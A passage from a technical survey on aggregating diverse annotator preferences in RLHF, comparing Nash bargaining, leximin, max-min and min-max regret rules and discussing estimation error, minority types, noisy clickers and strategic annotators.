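where the maximum is over policies that give every type a positive gain. A type that gains nothing makes the product zero, so the solution leaves no type worse off than before training. Nash derived the version with equal exponents $a_k$ from four axioms. The solution wastes no possible gain, treats people in identical positions identically, doesn't change if we rescale one person's utility, and doesn't change if options that nobody would have chosen disappear.

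With equal exponents, Nash bargaining and max-min give the same policy in the two-type population, with a reward of 1.23 for each type. Swapping responses 1 and 2 in any policy swaps the two types' payoffs. Under either objective, averaging an optimal policy with its swapped version gives a symmetric policy that is also optimal. Both types receive the same payoff under a symmetric policy, and both objectives then maximize that payoff.

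Weighting the types by size, instead of giving them equal exponents, breaks this symmetry. With exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, type A gets an expected reward of 1.24 and type B gets 1.21. After the KL penalty, their gains over the reference policy are 0.046 and 0.012, so type A gets nearly four fifths of the total gain. As type B's share of the population approaches zero, the rewards approach 1.25 and 1.20. Type B's gain also approaches zero, but it can't become negative because the fallback protects even a small type from loss.

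A simple floor on type B's expected reward would be less generous. If the developer maximizes the size-weighted average reward minus the penalty, while keeping type B's expected reward at 1.17 or more, type A gets 1.33 and type B gets 1.17.

The choice of fallback matters more than the choice of rule. Park and colleagues mention a version of Nash's solution that measures each person's gain from that person's lowest reward. In the two-type population, the lowest reward is 0 for both types, so the size-weighted version gives the same result as the Nash row of the earlier table, with type B at 0.97. The reference policy is a better fallback for ruling out harm from training, but Nash bargaining then preserves any unfairness already in that policy, as does max-min on gains. Max-min on raw rewards can remove that unfairness, but only by making the favoured type worse off than before training.

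Nash bargaining requires less information about utilities than the other rules. It subtracts each type's fallback utility, which cancels any constant added to that type's rewards. If the developer caps the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, doubling one type's rewards doubles the product of gains for every policy, so the solution stays the same. Neither the levels nor the units of utility then have to be comparable across types. With a KL penalty, units matter because the same penalty is subtracted from every type's gain.

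Critics object to this independence from scale because, as with a common range, a type that barely cares counts as much as any other. Annotators also don't really bargain, since none of them can veto a model and bring back the old one. A defender can reply that the data don't show how much each type cares in any common unit, so ignoring apparent intensity is more honest than trusting it. But a type with no preferences can never gain, so the rule has no solution unless the developer leaves that type out.

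### Leximin and the reward aggregation of Park and colleagues

Max-min depends only on the lowest payoff, so it may rank two policies as equal when one is better for everyone else. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the policies' lowest payoffs, then their second-lowest if those are equal, and so on, preferring the policy with the higher payoff at the first difference. The best argument for leximin is that it keeps the priority of the worst-off and never rejects a change that helps some types and harms none.

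Suppose a third type that gives all three responses a reward of 0 joins the two-type population, and the developer caps the KL divergence at 0.03. Every allowed policy then has a lowest expected reward of 0, so max-min cannot choose between them. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the expected rewards of types A and B, and picks the policy that gives each of them 1.23.

With the usual KL penalty, the indifferent type again makes the untrained reference the best policy under max-min, which leaves types A and B at 1.17. Leximin on penalized payoffs picks the same policy, because the penalty leaves no tie for it to break. A developer therefore benefits from leximin only by capping KL divergence instead of penalizing it, or by leaving the penalty out of the comparison between types.

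Leximin needs comparable levels for all types, not just the worst-off one. It also shares max-min's most controversial feature, that the smallest gain for the worst-off outweighs any loss to others. Estimated rewards make this worse, because an error of 0.001 turns a tie into a strict ranking and the higher payoffs no longer count. A softer rule avoids such jumps. Park and colleagues combine the rewards of $N$ annotators for each response by

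$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r)=\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

which approaches the average as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$. They describe the latter limit as leximin-based. The limiting value is only the minimum, but for any two fixed lists of rewards, a sufficiently negative $\alpha$ does rank them as leximin would. The difference may be invisible in practice. With $\alpha=-20$, the lists (0, 1.17, 1.17) and (0, 1.23, 1.23) get scores that differ by about five trillionths.

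They justify the formula by six axioms from social choice theory. It must rise when anyone's reward rises, treat annotators alike, and vary continuously. The choice between two options must not depend on people who are indifferent between them, and it must not change when the same constant is added to everyone's rewards. The sixth axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving reward from a better-off to a worse-off person never makes the outcome worse, which restricts $\alpha$ to zero or below. Under the power mean with $p$ between 1 and $-\infty$, multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same factor does not change the choice, but adding a constant can.

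Adding a constant $c$ to just one type's rewards still changes the result of Park and colleagues' formula. It has the same effect as multiplying that type's weight by $e^{\alpha c}$. With $\alpha=-1$, adding 1 to type B's rewards has the same effect as replacing nearly two thirds of its annotators' weight with nothing. Because the formula scores each response before the policy averages over them, it also favours compromises more than a power mean of expected rewards would:

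| $\alpha$ | Probability of response 3 | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| −5 | 0.65 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| −∞ | 0.69 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

### Guarantees when the rewards are estimated

All these rules assume known rewards. Zhong and colleagues, who first posted their work on RLHF with several parties in March 2024, analyse what happens when a developer has to estimate them. They assume that the developer knows which party made each comparison, that every party counts equally, and that the policy always gives the same response to a prompt. Their algorithm estimates a range of plausible rewards for each party and picks the policy with the best welfare under the least favourable of them. With probability $1-\delta$, the welfare lost compared with the best such policy is at most a constant times

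$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac M\delta\Big)}.$$

Here each of the $M$ parties makes $n$ comparisons, the responses have $d$ features, and the parties' preferences differ in only $r$ directions. $C^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. The second term shrinks as parties are added, because every party's comparisons help to find the shared directions.

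The bound is the same for the average, Nash welfare and the minimum. An error of at most 0.01 in every payoff changes both the average and the minimum by at most 0.01. Nash welfare behaves similarly only if payoffs stay well above zero, which Zhong and colleagues ensure by adding a constant to every reward. The guarantee would not carry over to bargaining from the reference policy, because gains over that policy can be small. In the two-type population, each type gains only 0.03 after the penalty, so an error of 0.01 is a third of the gain.

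For Nash welfare, they also prove approximate Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other deterministic policy can raise one party's payoff by more than a small fraction without lowering someone else's. That fraction is at most $M$ times the expression above, so the guarantee weakens as the number of parties grows. When parties make different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the smallest of these numbers, so the party with the least data limits the guarantees under all three rules.

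Park and colleagues prove a similar bound for every $\alpha$ and a lower bound that shrinks at the same rate with the number of comparisons per annotator. Their method fits a reward function to each annotator and needs no types, but it requires enough comparisons from every annotator.

### Nash welfare in a language model

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, apply Nash welfare to a problem where payoffs are easier to compare. Language models that adapt to a user's social group may answer factual questions less accurately for some groups. *TriAlign* trains a model to adapt its style but keep its facts the same. Its objective adds a logarithm to each group's return $R_i$, the total reward its simulated user collects in a conversation:

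$$\frac1m\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^m R_i+\lambda\log(R_i+\epsilon)\Big].$$

The logarithm turns the product in Nash welfare into a sum and gives more weight to improving a low return than a high one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with and without this term. On StereoSet, a test of social bias, the term raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 61.3% to 77.3% and average accuracy from 70.8% to 78.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 71.3% to 80.0% and average accuracy from 78.6% to 80.5%.

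The term improved accuracy for the average as well as the worst group, so it did more than redistribute accuracy. It also takes the logarithm of each conversation's return instead of each group's average return, so it penalizes bad answers within a group as well as inequality between groups. Nguyen and colleagues have an easier problem than a developer with unlabelled types, because they know every group and can answer each one differently. Accuracy also has a natural zero and the same unit for everyone, unlike a fitted reward.

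## What a minority type actually receives

A developer who trains a max-min policy wants to protect whichever type is worst-off, and may hope that this will protect small types as well. For a minority type, that hope rests on a chain of five conditions:

1. The fitting procedure gives the type a cluster of its own.
2. The reward model for that cluster describes what the type's members want.
3. Whenever the policy serves the type worst, the estimated rewards show it.
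4. The model can produce responses that suit the type without leaving another type even worse off.
5. The type gains on the prompts where its members disagree with everyone else.

A failure at any one of these points can undo the protection. The max-min rule does not depend on how many annotators a type has, but the steps that produce the rewards it uses do.

### A cluster of its own

A fit with too few types may split the majority by writing style and leave a small religious minority without a reward model, as in the earlier example. Adding more types may leave too little data for each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that very fine clusters may have this problem and that coarse ones can hide real differences between subgroups.

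A cluster that contains the whole minority may also contain many other people. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of annotators, and the algorithm places all of them correctly but also puts one in twenty majority annotators in the same cluster. Nearly half of the cluster then belongs to the majority. With the same error rate, the majority's share would be 17% for a minority with 20% of annotators and 83% for one with 1%. Such mistakes are likely when annotators have few labels, because their responsibilities are then uncertain.

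The reward model for a contaminated cluster is fitted to pooled comparisons from two groups. If the groups are about equally large and have opposite preferences, the model assigns nearly equal rewards to the responses they disagree on, so optimizing the policy with this model does little to favour the response that the minority prefers.

### The type with the least data can steer the policy

Now suppose the developer knows every annotator's type, so that only the rewards need estimating. Mukherjee and colleagues use a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao on how precisely comparisons determine a linear reward. Let $\theta_u$ be the true parameters of type $u$, $\hat\theta_u$ their estimate, $d$ the number of features, and $N_u$ the number of comparisons made by the type's members. Leaving out a small regularization term, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

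$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}.$$

The norm on the left mostly measures error in directions that the type's own comparisons cover, so the error in other directions may be larger. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. If every annotator labels the same number of comparisons, the bound for a type with 5% of annotators is 4.4 times the bound for the other 95%. For a type with 1%, the ratio is about ten.

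How much this matters depends on the objective. A max-min policy is the best policy for some weighted sum of the types' rewards, $\sum_k w_kr_k$. If the errors in the reward models are independent, and the variance for each type is inversely proportional to its number of comparisons, the variance of the sum is proportional to

$$\frac1N\sum_k\frac{w_k^2}{\eta_k},$$

where $N$ is the total number of comparisons. This is smallest when $w_k=\eta_k$, so the size-weighted average happens to be the combination that the data determine most precisely. The table compares it with two other choices of weights when there are two types. Each figure is the standard error as a multiple of the standard error under size weights.

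| Minority's share | Equal weights | All weight on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 10 |

If a minority type is worst-off, the max-min rule therefore optimizes hardest for the type whose preferences the developer knows least well.

The resulting errors don't average out. In the two-type population, suppose the reward model for type B gives response 1 a reward of 1 instead of 0. This error is plausible for a small type, since ten comparisons between responses 1 and 2 leave a standard error of about 1 in the estimated difference between their rewards. The max-min policy then gives the three responses probabilities of 0.41, 0.21 and 0.38. Both types appear to receive 1.40, but type B is actually the worst-off type and receives 0.99, less than the 1.17 it gets from the untrained model.

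The opposite mistake, a reward of −1 for response 1, makes type B look worse off than it is and raises its true reward to 1.35. The average of the two outcomes is 1.17, compared with 1.23 when the rewards are correct, so errors of this size would cancel the whole benefit of max-min training for type B.

### Sharing features between groups

SharedRep-RLHF, the remedy proposed by Mukherjee and colleagues, learns part of the reward model from all groups' comparisons. It gives group $u$ the parameters $\theta_u=Bw_u$, where the matrix $B$ contains $K$ features shared by all groups and $w_u$ contains the group's own $K$ nonnegative coefficients, which sum to one. The approach resembles the shared features of Park and colleagues. The reward models for film reviews are based on GPT-2, which represents a text by 768 numbers. A separate linear model has to estimate 768 coefficients from the minority's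 comparisons alone, whereas SharedRep-RLHF with $K=2$ uses those comparisons mainly to estimate how to mix two features.

The theory behind the method overstates how accurately it learns a small group's reward model. According to Mukherjee and colleagues' second lemma, the error for every group shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, however little data the group provides. This can't be right, because a group with no comparisons would then have an accurate reward model, even though the data would contain no information about which features it likes. The bound by Zhong and colleagues is more plausible, because its term for each party's own coefficients shrinks only as that party provides more comparisons.

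Another theorem gives a lower bound on SharedRep-RLHF's advantage over separate reward models when the dataset is large enough, but that bound is zero. It is proportional to the smallest reward gap that any parameters in the model class can produce on their most informative prompt, and the class includes $B=0$, which gives every response the same reward. The case for shared features therefore depends on the experiments.

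### Tests with small minorities

Mukherjee et al. repeated the film-review experiment of Chakraborty et al., varying the minority's share from 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only when that share was about 20%.

They then compared MaxMin-RLHF with SharedRep-RLHF on two tasks with simulated groups. On film reviews, the majority now wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both groups gave correct answers a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to a Socratic style that uses guiding questions. The policies were GPT-2 for reviews and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for mathematics.

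The benchmark for each task was a max-min policy trained on the true rewards. A method's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer scores higher than the benchmark's, so a policy as good as the benchmark would win about half the time. Each minority cell in the table gives the average score followed by the win rate. The last column gives the majority's average score, taken from the extended version of the paper.

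| Task and minority share | Minority, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority, SharedRep-RLHF | Majority, MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.59 / 21.4% | 0.69 / 25.3% | 0.45 |
| Reviews, 5% | 0.63 / 25.2% | 0.69 / 26.0% | 0.57 |
| Reviews, 10% | 0.65 / 28.3% | 0.71 / 31.8% | 0.59 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.67 / 24.0% | 0.72 / 31.5% | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.24 / 19.9% | 0.31 / 29.7% | 0.41 |
| Mathematics, 5% | 0.14 / 4.9% | 0.29 / 25.3% | 0.69 |
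| Mathematics, 10% | 0.19 / 11.4% | 0.29 / 28.9% | 0.57 |
| Mathematics, 15% | 0.32 / 30.5% | 0.28 / 24.9% | 0.54 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.30 / 31.7% | 0.27 / 22.8% | 0.52 |

On film reviews, shared features helped the minority at every minority share tested. With a 1% minority, MaxMin-RLHF gave the majority a score of only 0.45, compared with 0.69 for SharedRep-RLHF and 0.85 for the benchmark. The majority supplied 99% of the data, so a shortage of majority data can't explain MaxMin-RLHF's low score. The score is consistent with a badly fitted minority reward steering the policy, in which case the max-min rule can hurt everyone.

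MaxMin-RLHF fails most clearly on mathematics with a 5% minority. The minority's answers beat the benchmark only 4.9% of the time, against 25.3% with shared features. The minority's true score was 0.14, while the majority's was 0.69. MaxMin-RLHF is designed to raise the lowest reward, so it would have corrected this if the estimated rewards had shown that the minority was worst-off.

At minority shares of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the minority was higher by 5.6 and 8.9 percentage points. Mukherjee and colleagues write that their method "again dominates" on minority win rate, but the improvements they cite occur only at the three smaller shares. The reversal probably occurs because the 16 shared features can't fully represent what the minority wants, a limitation that matters more once a separate model has enough data.

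The estimation argument doesn't explain some of these results. MaxMin-RLHF served the mathematics minority better when that minority supplied 1% of the data than when it supplied 5% or 10%, the opposite of what we would expect from that argument. SharedRep-RLHF gave the minority slightly lower scores as the minority supplied more data. The reported margins of error are about 0.003, but they may not include variation between training runs. I trust the large gap between the two methods at 5% more than the exact share at which their ranking reverses.

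In a smaller dialogue test in the extended version, the majority valued harmlessness and, to some extent, helpfulness, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. The majority was worst-off under both policies, so the result was worse by the max-min standard. Under the benchmark policy, however, the minority was worst-off, scoring 0.03 to the majority's 0.44.

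SharedRep-RLHF also had an advantage in tuning, because Mukherjee and colleagues chose the number of features using true scores and win rates, which a developer wouldn't have. More importantly, both methods were given the group each comparison came from, so the results leave out clustering errors, which would affect the smallest minorities most.

### Compromises and contested prompts

Accurate rewards do not guarantee a good outcome for the minority. On mathematics, the benchmark policy was given both groups' true rewards but scored only 0.41 for the minority and 0.78 for the majority. It is hard for an answer to be both brief and Socratic, and a small model trained on mathematics may produce guiding questions too rarely for training to reinforce them. On film reviews, where a short and positive text pleases both groups, the benchmark's scores were 0.81 and 0.85.

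A type may get lower reward on the prompts its members care about even if its average reward rises. The max-min objective averages each type's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum across types, so gains on easy prompts can offset losses on contested ones.

Suppose 90% of prompts are easy, like the question about the South African president, and both types want the same answer. Training improves these answers, which raises type A's reward by 0.5 and type B's by 0.8. On the other 10%, the types want opposite replies. Each values its own favourite at 2 and the other type's at 0, and the untrained model picks between them at random. Leaving out the KL penalty, the developer can choose between three policies:

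| Reply to contested prompts | Type A's average gain | Type B's average gain | Type B's gain on contested prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always type A's favourite | 0.55 | 0.62 | −1 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Always type B's favourite | 0.35 | 0.82 | +1 |

The max-min rule chooses the first policy because its lowest average gain is 0.55. Type B then gets the reply it dislikes on every contested prompt and is worse off on those prompts than before training. Type B still appears to be the better-off type because it gained more from the easy prompts. The numbers in the table are gains over the untrained model, so the free constants in the reward models do not affect this result.

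Taking the minimum separately for each prompt would make the policy choose randomly between replies to the contested prompts. Min-max regret would do the same in this example, because both types already get their preferred answer to every easy prompt, so those prompts add no regret. With min-max regret, a type's gain on one contested topic can still offset its loss on another.

A developer can also check the contested prompts directly, and can use the fitted reward models to help find them, since the models disagree most on these prompts. This works only if the minority's reward model is accurate, which is least likely for a small type.

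### Evidence from real annotators

Most of the experiments so far used simulated groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) instead studied people in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with ordinary DPO and computed its preference margin for annotators with different levels of education. The margin is the log-probability of the response the annotator chose minus that of the rejected one. In both datasets, education groups with few annotators tended to have below-average margins. Averaging over all comparisons hid this because those groups contributed few of them.

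Their method, MixDPO, replaces the fixed coefficient $\beta$ in DPO with a random one. Each choice has the probability

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

and training learns the distribution $p(\beta)$ together with the policy. The method neither infers types nor uses group labels in training. On PRISM, with Pythia-2.8B as the model, it raised the margins for demographic groups and also the overall average. The share of answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to those of the model before preference training rose from 51% with DPO to 60% or 62%, depending on the form of $p(\beta)$. The form with the larger gain did much worse than DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the share fell from 69% to 58%.

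The gains for small groups are encouraging but hard to interpret. As with EM-DPO, larger margins don't necessarily mean more accurate rankings. The test used 425 comparisons per dataset, so a group with 5% of them had about 21. People with the same education also don't necessarily share a reward function.

Imai and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of MixDPO. It models how strongly people respond to one shared notion of quality, so it can't represent a group that wants the opposite of what others want. It may even give such a group less influence than DPO does. A choice that contradicts the policy keeps nearly its full effect on training under DPO, no matter how confident the policy is, but under MixDPO the effect fades as confidence grows. With the starting settings for the Gamma distribution, one of the two forms Imai and colleagues tried, a choice that contradicts an implicit reward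 gap of 5 has less than a third of the effect it would have under DPO.

In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) inferred groups of real people from 1,300 conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated the replies from 1 to 5. They used EM with hard assignment to split users into two clusters, each with its own language model. Each user was placed in the cluster whose model better predicted that user's dialogues. The models predict ratings, so the experiment doesn't test a policy that writes replies.

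With the strongest version of clustering, the weighted F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose from 0.37 to 0.70 for the minority and from 0.85 to 0.87 for the majority. But "minority" here means users who rated at most 60% of replies above 3. Both groups were more likely to give high ratings to emotional support than to practical help, so they differed less in what they wanted than in how generously they rated, which pairwise comparisons would not reveal.

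The minority model may mostly have learned that these users are dissatisfied. In all three versions, clustering made the model much better at predicting the minority's low ratings. In two of them, it became worse at predicting their high ratings, and in one of those the F1 score fell from 0.49 to 0.18. Within the minority, scores varied widely between subgroups and were zero for a few subgroups of two to four users. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method models some minority subgroups poorly.

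### Remedies for scarce data

A developer can collect more data from poorly served people or make better use of the data already collected. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. AI simulators label most comparisons cheaply, but they imitate some people less accurately than others. The method estimates which further human labels would raise welfare most, and prioritizes a designated group and people the simulators imitate poorly. Policies trained with human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in average predictive utility between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels.

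Collecting extra comparisons from small types addresses the estimation problem directly, because equal precision for all types requires about as many comparisons from a small type as from a large one. However, the developer has to know which annotators belong to the small types. If types are unlabelled, the developer could run EM once and then collect more comparisons from annotators who probably belong to the smallest cluster. This would help a minority only if the first fit had found it.

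*PAFO* takes the second approach. Once it has a specialist reward model for each labelled group, it trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's reward gaps on that group's data. One of its tests simulated 500 users who each preferred one of five response styles. Three styles had 5% of users each, and the other two had 25% and 60%. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the choices of the three small types together and of the two large ones.

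| Reward model | Small types | Large types |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With the user's identity and history as input | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with more weight on the small types' data | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Specialists for the small types | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| *PAFO* | 74.5% | 78.7% |

*PAFO* improved predictions for the small types with almost no loss for the large ones. Most of the improvement over the pooled fit came from giving the reward model the user's identity, and *PAFO* itself added a further 4.8 points. After training, it needs no group labels, but it needs the user's identity and past choices. The experiment tested only the reward model, and a policy that gives every user the same answer couldn't use this information. The result is therefore evidence that a developer can learn a small type's rewards, but it doesn't show whether one policy can satisfy that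 type.

Gopinadh and colleagues instead inferred the groups by running k-means clustering on the texts that their simulated raters preferred, then fitted one reward model per cluster. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Even so, accuracy rose by 28 and 33 percentage points for the two groups that the pooled model had served worst, and by 7 points for the third. Imperfect clusters can therefore be much better than none. But the three groups were equally large, so there was no small cluster for mistakes to overwhelm, as there was in the 5% example. The experiment also tested only reward models.

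### No full test on human data

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole method on people. This would require inferring types from unlabelled human choices, fitting a reward model for each type, training one max-min policy, and asking members of a small type to judge its answers. The table shows which of these parts existing studies cover.

| Study | Annotators | Types | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
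| Chakraborty and colleagues | Simulated | Inferred, from equal groups | Policy |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Simulated from opinion polls | Inferred | Policy |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Simulated | Given | Policy |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Real survey answers | Given | Policy |
| Imai and colleagues | Real | None; groups used only for evaluation | Policy |
| Fu and colleagues | Real | Inferred | Rating predictor |
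| *PAFO* | Simulated | Given in training | Reward model |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | Simulated | Inferred | Reward model |

Chidambaram and colleagues use the closest method, but they merged their policies by min-max regret instead of the max-min rule. Ramesh and colleagues use the closest data, but their policy receives the country as an input, so it doesn't have to compromise between countries.

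PRISM would allow a fuller test, because it links each person's ratings to a survey of their background. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that such detailed records are rare in public preference data. It uses them to test whether sortition, a lottery that selects a representative panel of raters, changes how a trained model behaves. To test max-min training, researchers could withhold the survey answers until the policy is trained, then check whether any cluster corresponds to a small group with distinct preferences. They could then recruit new members of that group to compare the policy's answers with those of a policy trained on pooled preferences, using prompts on which the groups disagree.

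## Noisy and strategic annotators under a worst-off rule

The max-min rule protects small types because it doesn't weight types by their number of annotators. It therefore also gives influence to any other small cluster that expectation-maximization (EM) returns, whether its members are a real minority, careless workers or people trying to steer the model.

### One cluster of random clickers can block training

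Suppose some annotators click at random and EM puts them in a cluster of their own. They pick each response half of the time, so with enough data their reward model is flat, giving every response the same reward. Suppose also that the developer removes the arbitrary constants by giving every type's reward a mean of zero under the reference policy. The flat reward $r_0$ is then zero everywhere, and for any policy $\pi$

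$$\min_k\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;=\;-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;0.$$

The reference policy scores zero, because every type has a mean reward of zero under it and the penalty vanishes, and every other policy scores less. Training therefore changes nothing, however few the random clickers are and however much the other types could have gained. In the MaxMin-RLHF loop, the noise cluster becomes the worst-off as soon as all the real types have gained something. A training step for that cluster can't raise its reward, so it only moves the policy back towards the reference.

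A fitted reward is never perfectly flat, but a nearly flat one is almost as harmful. The objective cannot exceed the best penalized value the noise cluster could reach alone. That value is roughly the variance of the cluster's rewards under the reference policy, divided by $2\beta$. In the two-type population, types A and B can each gain 0.03 over the reference policy after the penalty. Adding a noise cluster with rewards of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 caps the objective at 0.01.

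Without the normalization, the result depends on the flat reward's constant. In the two-type population, a constant above 1.23 makes the noise cluster harmless, and one below 1.17 blocks training completely. By the entropy lemma of Mukherjee and colleagues, this cluster would be the worst-off in both cases.

Robust DPO, the method of Ramesh and colleagues that minimizes the largest loss of any group, has the same weakness. A group that chooses at random has an average loss of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, under every policy. The reference policy already has that loss for every group, so training cannot lower the maximum. By contrast, under the expected-utility objective, random clicking by 5% of annotators only shrinks everyone else's contribution by 5%, which has about the same effect as raising $\beta$ by 5%.

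### Min-max regret ignores a flat reward

A type with a flat reward loses nothing when the policy suits somebody else:

$$R_0(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_0]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0]=0.$$

Adding the noise cluster therefore does not change the min-max regret objective of Chidambaram and colleagues, and types A and B still receive 1.23 each. This also seems fair to people who are sincerely indifferent, since no choice of policy makes them worse off.

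Agarwal and Zhang (2022) make the same argument for prediction models in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. In their example, one population always produces the value 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 by a coin toss. A model must give both populations the same estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. The average loss on the coin-toss population is 0.29 with the first estimate and 0.26 with the second, so a rule that minimizes the largest loss picks 0.6. This raises the loss on the predictable population from 0.04 to 0.25 to reduce a mostly unavoidable loss on the other by 0.03. Measured against the better of the two estimates for each population, the largest regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and only 0.03 for 0.3. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) also discusses this failure and proposes a method that adapts to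 unknown noise levels.

Minimizing the maximum regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 for two groups, and a second has losses of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. Most people would choose the second, but min-max regret selects the first. This is because a third model has zero loss for the first group, though it has the highest possible loss for the second. The first group's regret is therefore large under both of the other models, and the slight difference in its loss determines the choice between them.

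Using regret also doesn't help if the reward model fits noise as a preference. Ten random choices between two responses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and a 7 to 3 split gives a fitted reward gap of 0.85. EM makes such splits more likely by grouping random clickers whose choices happen to agree. The resulting cluster has regret like any other, and the policy will give up some of the other types' reward to reduce it.

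### Defences that can also exclude a minority

The simplest defence is a minimum cluster size. A 5% cut-off removes small noise clusters, but it also removes a real type with 3% of annotators, and it does nothing if 10% of annotators click at random.

A developer could instead discard clusters whose reward models are nearly flat or fail to predict held-out choices. This test depends less on cluster size, but a small type can still fail it because it has too little data or because majority annotators wrongly assigned to its cluster cancel out its preferences.

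Another approach is to estimate each annotator's reliability. *Users as Annotators* uses EM to do this for ordinary chatbot users, who have little reason to label carefully. The two responses in each comparison come from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users pick the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, then user $j$ picks it with probability

$$\tfrac12+a_j\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big),$$

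where $a_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The E-step calculates a posterior distribution for each user's attentiveness, and the M-step updates its distribution across all users. The developer then trains only on the choices of the users who seem most attentive. In tests with 400 simulated users, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the DPO-trained model's win rate over its starting point by between one and six percentage points.

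These tests included no minority tastes, because a single reward model determined what every attentive user would choose. With real minorities, the method can mistake their taste for carelessness. Suppose most attentive people prefer the stronger model's response 80% of the time, but a minority likes short, plain answers and prefers it only 55% of the time. The formula gives these careful users an attentiveness of about 0.17. For users who consistently prefer the weaker model, it would give a negative number, which the algorithm replaces with zero. *Users as Annotators* acknowledges that the data cannot separate taste from attention if $\mu$ may differ freely between users. It suggests grouping users who share the same $\mu$, for example by academic field, but a developer looking for unlabelled types doesn't know the groups.

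Asking people the same question twice is a better check because it compares each person's answers only with their own, but it may still exclude a type with mild preferences. People with a reward gap of 2 repeat their first choice 79% of the time, while people with a gap of 0.5 do so only 53% of the time, barely more often than random clickers.

Size-weighted rules limit a noise cluster's influence to its share of the annotators, but they limit a minority's influence in the same way. If type B makes up 5% of the two-type population, maximizing expected utility gives it a reward of 0.73, compared with 0.68 under a policy that ignores it.

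### Exaggeration and false types

Random clickers do damage by accident, but an annotator who knows the rule can lie to get a better outcome. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, and they show that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. In their example, both annotators value response *a* at 0.5, and response *b* is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. The rule picks *a*. If the first annotator pretends that *a* is worth nothing, the rule picks *b*, and that annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. The example assumes that the policy always gives the same response. If the policy can randomize, the same lie makes it give *b* 57% of the time, and the first annotator gets 0.64, still more than the 0.5 from reporting honestly.

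When an algorithm fits one reward model per type, a single liar in a large type has little influence. Liars have more influence if they pose as a separate type. Suppose a few members of type B pretend to dislike response 3, the compromise, as much as response 1. They choose between responses 1 and 3 at random, and pick response 2 over response 3 in 88% of comparisons instead of 62%. If EM gives them their own reward model, with values of 0, 2 and 0 for responses 1, 2 and 3, the max-min policy reduces the probability of the compromise from 0.45 to 0.24 and raises that of response 2 from 0.27 to 0.47. The pretenders' true reward rises from 1.23 to 1.30, while type A's falls from 1.23 to 0.94. The honest members of type B no longer affect the policy, so the number of pretenders doesn't matter as long as EM gives them their own reward model.

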